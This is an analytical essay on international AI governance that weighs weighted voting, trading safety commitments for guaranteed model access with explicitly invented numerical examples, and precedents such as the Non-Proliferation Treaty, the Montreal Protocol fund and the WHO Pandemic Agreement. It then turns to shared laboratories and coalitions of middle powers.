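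In an AI organisation with weighted voting, each country's influence would depend on the formula. Suppose that an organisation of all 193 UN members divided 5% of its votes equally and the rest according to computing power, using the estimates of where AI chips are. The United States would have about 74% of the votes, China 10%, and the other 191 countries 16% between them. Lesotho would have about 0.03%, roughly a twentieth of its share under one state, one vote. If important decisions needed 85% of the votes, the United States could block them alone and China could not, so China would have little reason to join. Weighting by population instead would give the United States only about 4%, so it would have little reason to join.

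The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining of the deep seabed, offers a compromise. Its council divides members into groups with different interests, and major decisions need the support of each group as well as a two-thirds majority. An AI body could likewise require separate majorities among countries with a lot of computing power and countries with little. Lesotho would then share a veto with others in its position, and poorer countries could not outvote the United States and China. The most powerful states may still not join. The United States has never joined the Seabed Authority. Forethought links this to the lack of weighted voting there, but the US Senate has also never approved the treaty behind it.

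## Trading safety commitments for access

Governments sometimes accept rules they dislike in order to join an organisation that offers something they want. Several researchers have suggested using access to AI in this way. Countries would accept safety rules, such as inspections of their data centres or limits on what their companies may train, and in return the states and companies with the strongest models would guarantee them use of those models. None of the existing forums offers this exchange. The closest example so far is the deal that got the Emirati company G42 its American chips.

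### What a country gains by joining

A government has reason to join such an agreement if

(1 − r)A + S − C ≥ O

- A is the value of the promised access, if it lasts.
- r is the chance that the supplier withdraws it.
- S is the extra safety the country gets by joining.
- C is the cost of following the rules.
- O is the value of the best outside offer, such as a free open-weight model.

S is easy to overestimate because a country that stays out also becomes safer if 50 other countries stop their companies from training dangerous models. S includes only the safety the country would miss by staying out, such as incident warnings that go only to members.

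All the numbers in this example are invented. Access is worth $100 million a year to a mid-sized country, membership adds safety worth $10 million, and following the rules costs $30 million. The table varies the other two quantities.

| Invented case | r | O ($ million) | Value of joining ($ million) | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable supplier, modest free model | 10% | 50 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 | Yes |
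| Unreliable supplier | 40% | 50 | 60 + 10 − 30 = 40 | No |
| Much better free model | 10% | 75 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 | No |
| Better free model, firmer guarantee | 2% | 75 | 98 + 10 − 30 = 78 | Yes |
| Unreliable supplier that also blocks the free model's chips | 40% | 30 | 60 + 10 − 30 = 40 | Yes |

If the country can use the modest free model instead, it stays out of the agreement once it thinks the chance of its access being withdrawn is above 30%. The US government cut off access to two models in June 2026, so no foreign ministry can assume that chance is zero.

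The highest chance of withdrawal a country can accept is probably lower, because losing access can be worse than never having had it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits is more vulnerable if the supplier breaks its promise. Suppose the invented country runs its tax office on the model and would have to spend $60 million to replace the model if it lost access. The highest chance of withdrawal it can accept then falls from 30% to about 19%.

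In the last row of the table, the country joins but ends up worse off than before the supplier restricted the chips, with $40 million of value instead of the $50 million it got from the free model. Dennis and colleagues describe the same tactic, in which leading states restrict a technology that would have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions. A country's signature is therefore poor evidence that the terms are fair.

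The gap between A and O also changes with the technology. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". In the first row of the table the premium is $50 million, and it must be at least $30 million to cover the risk of withdrawal and the net cost of the rules. Open-weight models that trail by only a few months keep the premium small for most office work. The premium would grow if progress were fast and hard to copy, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the United States to restrict access most in that case, so the risk of withdrawal would grow too.

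### What a supplier gains by sharing

The supplier has to gain as well. Its condition can take a similar form:

V + T − K − pM − L ≥ N

Here V is the money and political support that the supplier receives, and T is the safety it gains from the other country's commitments. K is the cost of providing and supervising access. p is the chance of serious misuse, M is the harm it would do, and L is the advantage the supplier loses to competitors. N is what the supplier would get from ordinary sales without any agreement.

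With invented values again, let V be $40 million, T $25 million, K $10 million, L $5 million and N $20 million. Misuse would do $1 billion of harm and has a 2% chance, so the expected loss is $20 million. Sharing is then worth $30 million, more than the $20 million from ordinary sales. If the chance of misuse is 4%, sharing is worth only $10 million, so the supplier refuses.

A supplier can reduce misuse by keeping the power to cut off a customer's access, but that power also raises the risk that honest customers will lose access. This is the main difficulty with trading safety commitments for access. The two sides could reduce it by listing the grounds for withdrawal in advance and letting an outside panel decide whether they apply. However, a government that sees a cyberattack under way will not want to wait for a panel, so the agreement would probably have to allow a short emergency suspension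 with a review afterwards.

The advantage a state loses by sharing is also hard to judge. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing can backfire. A state that is far behind may not bother to race, but if shared technology brings it closer to the leader, it may decide that it can win and start taking risks. Sharing money or finished products should be safer in this respect because it does less to help a rival build its own models.

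The risks also vary by subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), co-written by Yoshua Bengio, assesses each area of safety research by how far cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities or expose secrets. It rates methods for verifying that others keep an agreement as one of the more suitable areas. As a precedent, the United States shares space tracking data even with China because a satellite collision would harm both.

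The poorest countries would struggle to meet the supplier's condition. Lesotho has no company that could train a dangerous model, so its promise not to train one adds almost nothing to T. If T in the example were $5 million instead of $25 million, the supplier would refuse. An agreement based on this exchange would reward countries that could train dangerous models, and might encourage some to look as though they could. Small states can offer other help, such as policing chip smuggling or reporting incidents, but this is worth less to the supplier.

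### Reactors for renouncing the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is the most often mentioned precedent. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members gave up any right to such weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate on disarmament.

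About 190 states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only four countries besides the original five nuclear powers are believed to have nuclear weapons: India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade.

The promise of access has a weaker record. Around 30 countries run nuclear power stations, but the treaty sets no quantities and each supplier decides what to sell. After India tested a bomb in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the exporting countries tightened their rules for everyone. In 2008 they exempted India from the main restriction, so a country that had never signed the treaty could buy reactors and fuel. Dennis and colleagues note that the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states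 has become more contentious over time.

The offer of reactors may have contributed little to the treaty's success. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and many countries wanted above all to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb. In terms of the joining condition, countries joined largely because of S and only slightly because of A.

Nuclear material is also easier to control than AI. Enriched uranium comes from a few large plants and inspectors can weigh it, though they still missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours. Counting AI chips would be closer to nuclear inspection, but inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were being used for. Civilian nuclear fuel needs further processing before anyone can make a bomb from it, whereas the same AI model can repair a hospital's software or attack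 it.

### A fund for replacing ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out at first, because the substitutes cost more and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra cost of switching. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if more large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

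The fund has since approved more than $4 billion. It could pay for the new machinery a refrigerator factory needed to stop using CFCs, for example, but not for an unrelated expansion. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the money. The protocol also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive.

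Every UN member eventually ratified the protocol, and countries have ended about 99% of their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. But in 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and air samples later pointed to eastern China as a major source. Emissions fell after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown.

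This is the best of the three precedents for a poor country, because the fund paid the cost of compliance directly. In the invented example, an extra $10 million a year would be just enough to bring in the country that refused an unreliable supplier. A similar AI fund could pay for a testing laboratory, secure servers and the salaries of the people who write the required reports.

But the chemical industry had advantages that AI lacks. Companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so complying did not mean giving up refrigerators. The cost of converting a factory was also fairly predictable, while the cost of AI safety rules would change with each generation of models. Finally, air sampling can detect secret CFC production, but not the secret training of a dangerous model.

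### Virus samples for vaccines

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under its central exchange, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share the products they develop from them. According to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to the WHO as they produce it during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share and providing the rest at affordable prices.

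The exchange has not started because governments haven't finished the annex that sets out its details. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it. In November, after a ninth round of talks, they were still aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Once the annex is done, 60 countries will still have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026.

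The main dispute is over when a manufacturer becomes legally bound to share. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that in December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would link access to samples with enforceable duties from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that blanket duties could slow early research, burden small companies and push users to get their data elsewhere. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of the eighth round were calling for contracts.

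The two designs under consideration come from the Africa Group and the EU. Under the Africa Group's design, countries or regional centres would keep the samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign an agreement before using them. The EU's would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with more than one way to get access. Both would give each sample a permanent identifier so that a country could trace what happened to it.

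Manufacturers also have an alternative to a deal, since they may find a pathogen's sequence in an open database. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan responded by distinguishing "availability somewhere" from timely, lawful and traceable access. That is a good argument for a company that fears lawsuits, and it would also apply to a ministry choosing between a supported AI service and a free download of uncertain origin.

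Poor countries have a stronger position in bargaining over virus samples and vaccines than they would in a bargain over AI, because a new virus may appear first on their territory and manufacturers need samples urgently. AI developers need data, minerals and electricity, but they can usually get these from several places. An AI supplier can also withdraw a model or quietly replace it with a weaker version, which isn't possible with a vaccine dose that has been delivered. Governments have struggled for this long to agree on sharing vaccines, even though doses are easy to count, so a guarantee of AI access will probably take them at least as long.

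### Benefits tied to safety rules

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. A supplier could share the resources for building AI, the use of finished systems, or money. Much of their report concerns development, but one option it describes is to make benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. Every country gains from common safety standards, yet each may gain more by ignoring them while others comply. Countries would have less reason to ignore them if doing so could lose them access.

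One version would be an American-led alliance modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme through which the United States offered civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to safe development and keep high-risk frontier models from non-members. The US government and the recipients would have to agree, and American developers would have to supply the models. China could refuse to join and make a rival offer, which would raise the value of O for everyone else.

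To check compliance, members could require audits and regular reports. Cloud companies could classify the jobs running on shared chips to see whether a customer was training a high-risk model. Dennis and colleagues also discuss chips with built-in controls but think these need much more research. If a country uses a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can enforce limits itself.

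*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a tougher arrangement in which an international body certifies states that meet safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. This might work for chips, which pass through customs, but it is unlikely to work for open-weight models, which can be downloaded.

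The most serious criticism of conditional access is that it invites coercion. Once a country's clinics depend on a foreign model, the supplier could threaten to remove it unless the country votes a certain way or accepts a military base. To guard against this, Dennis and colleagues want recipients to help design the arrangements and suppliers to give credible assurances, but they don't say what would make an assurance credible.

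A supplier could deposit a model's weights with a neutral body, which would release them to members if the supplier broke its promise of access. Developers would resist this for their newest models. They might accept it for a year-old model, since open-weight models would probably have caught up by then, but that would also make the deposit worth less to members.

Suppliers can avoid some of these problems by starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow applications for health or farming, which Dennis and colleagues recommend doing immediately. A supplier can't easily take back a fibre-optic cable, for example. But the supplier then bears the risk, because the recipient can stop following the safety rules and keep the cable. Providing the support in stages, after each inspection, would protect both sides better than one large gift.

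Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. This again raises the question of trust, because the promise costs a company little until a large payment falls due. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns on a similar principle but has since dropped the cap.

### A laboratory with many owners

A country that owns part of its AI supplier has less reason to fear being cut off. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that states create a joint laboratory by treaty to develop advanced AI and share the benefits among themselves. Members would enforce a worldwide ban on such work outside the laboratory. The laboratory would choose its staff for expertise and international balance, after checks for security and conflicts of interest.

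The United States and China would both have to agree, since a ban that left out either would fail. Their companies would have to stop or transfer their most valuable work. Inspectors would need to know where large numbers of chips are and what they are running. The host country would also need to be monitored, because it could seize the machines in a crisis. Spreading the machines over several countries would reduce that danger, with some loss of speed and security.

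The leaders have no obvious reason to give up their lead. They might do so if they came to fear an uncontrolled race more than they valued winning it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited some nuclear weapons. But those treaties left both countries with large arsenals, and MAGIC would require much more. A single laboratory would also give whoever controlled it extraordinary power, even if dozens of governments were on the board.

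*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a less drastic body, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could develop AI or acquire it from existing companies and distribute it to people the market serves badly. Members and development programmes would pool their money, and local businesses and governments would help decide what to build. A few willing states could start it without a worldwide ban. But if it bought access from an American company, the US government could cut it off as easily as any other customer. To guarantee access, it would have to hold its own model weights, and its members would have to agree on who could be trusted with them.

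*International Agreements on AI Safety* also reviews proposals to limit the laboratory to safety research. Rivals would have less to fear from such a laboratory, and poor countries would receive better safety knowledge from it, but not a model to use.

### Middle powers that pool their money and leverage

Countries such as Japan, France and Canada might do better by acting together than by waiting for an offer. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, argues that allied democracies should build their own frontier models. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. For the G7 without the United States, that would be roughly 0.6% of economic output each year.

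The sum is affordable in principle, but finance ministries would be hard to persuade. The long-standing UN target for foreign aid is only slightly higher, at 0.7% of national income, and just five of 31 OECD donors exceeded it in 2023. The money also would not guarantee a competitive model. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest more than $500 billion between them in 2026, mostly for AI. The members would also have to agree on where to put the data centres and which countries' companies get the contracts. Checking whether each treasury had paid its share would be simple by comparison.

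*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that countries compete on how well they adapt frontier AI to government and business, rather than on building it. Adapting models costs much less than building them, and a hospital gains more from a system its doctors use well than from a national model they avoid. But this strategy depends on continued access, so a country that follows it still needs protection against being cut off.

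Forethought suggests that countries host secure data centres for the frontier companies in return for guaranteed access. The companies would need the host's permission and would gain a stronger position against their own government. This looks useful for a country with cheap electricity, but the companies can't promise that Washington will never issue another order. A contract that requires them to leave working machines behind would help more than one that only entitles the host to compensation.

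Some countries also have leverage through the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that print chips, and South Korean companies produce much of the memory that AI chips need. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that such chokepoints are valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable when AI threatens middle powers most. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* similarly argues that a country's contribution has to be important enough that a great power can't simply exploit the country's dependence. Members of an alliance could agree that they would all review their exports if any one of them had its access cut off.

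The US government could retaliate with tariffs or by withdrawing military protection, and a Dutch ban on exporting chip machines would also hurt the Dutch company that makes them. Each member would therefore be tempted to make a separate deal. Supporters can reply that the alliance would not need to carry out its threat often, because even a moderate chance of losing chip machines might make the US government give notice before it restricts a model.

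Cooperation among middle powers can also reduce C. The Bennett School (2026), a policy institute at Cambridge University, favours small coalitions whose members accept each other's rules, even when they differ, if they achieve equal safety. If Canada recognised a Japanese test as equivalent to its own, a developer could run one test and sell in both markets. Each government would have to let the others examine its testers' work, or the country with the weakest test would set the standard for all.

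Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes, more modestly than Leicht, that middle powers can't match the United States or China individually but can preserve some choice together. That seems realistic for countries with money or an important industry. Malawi has neither $10 billion to contribute nor a chip factory, so an alliance of middle powers would have little commercial reason to include it. It could still benefit if the alliance published its models or sold access to poor countries at cost, but it would again depend on a promise made by others.
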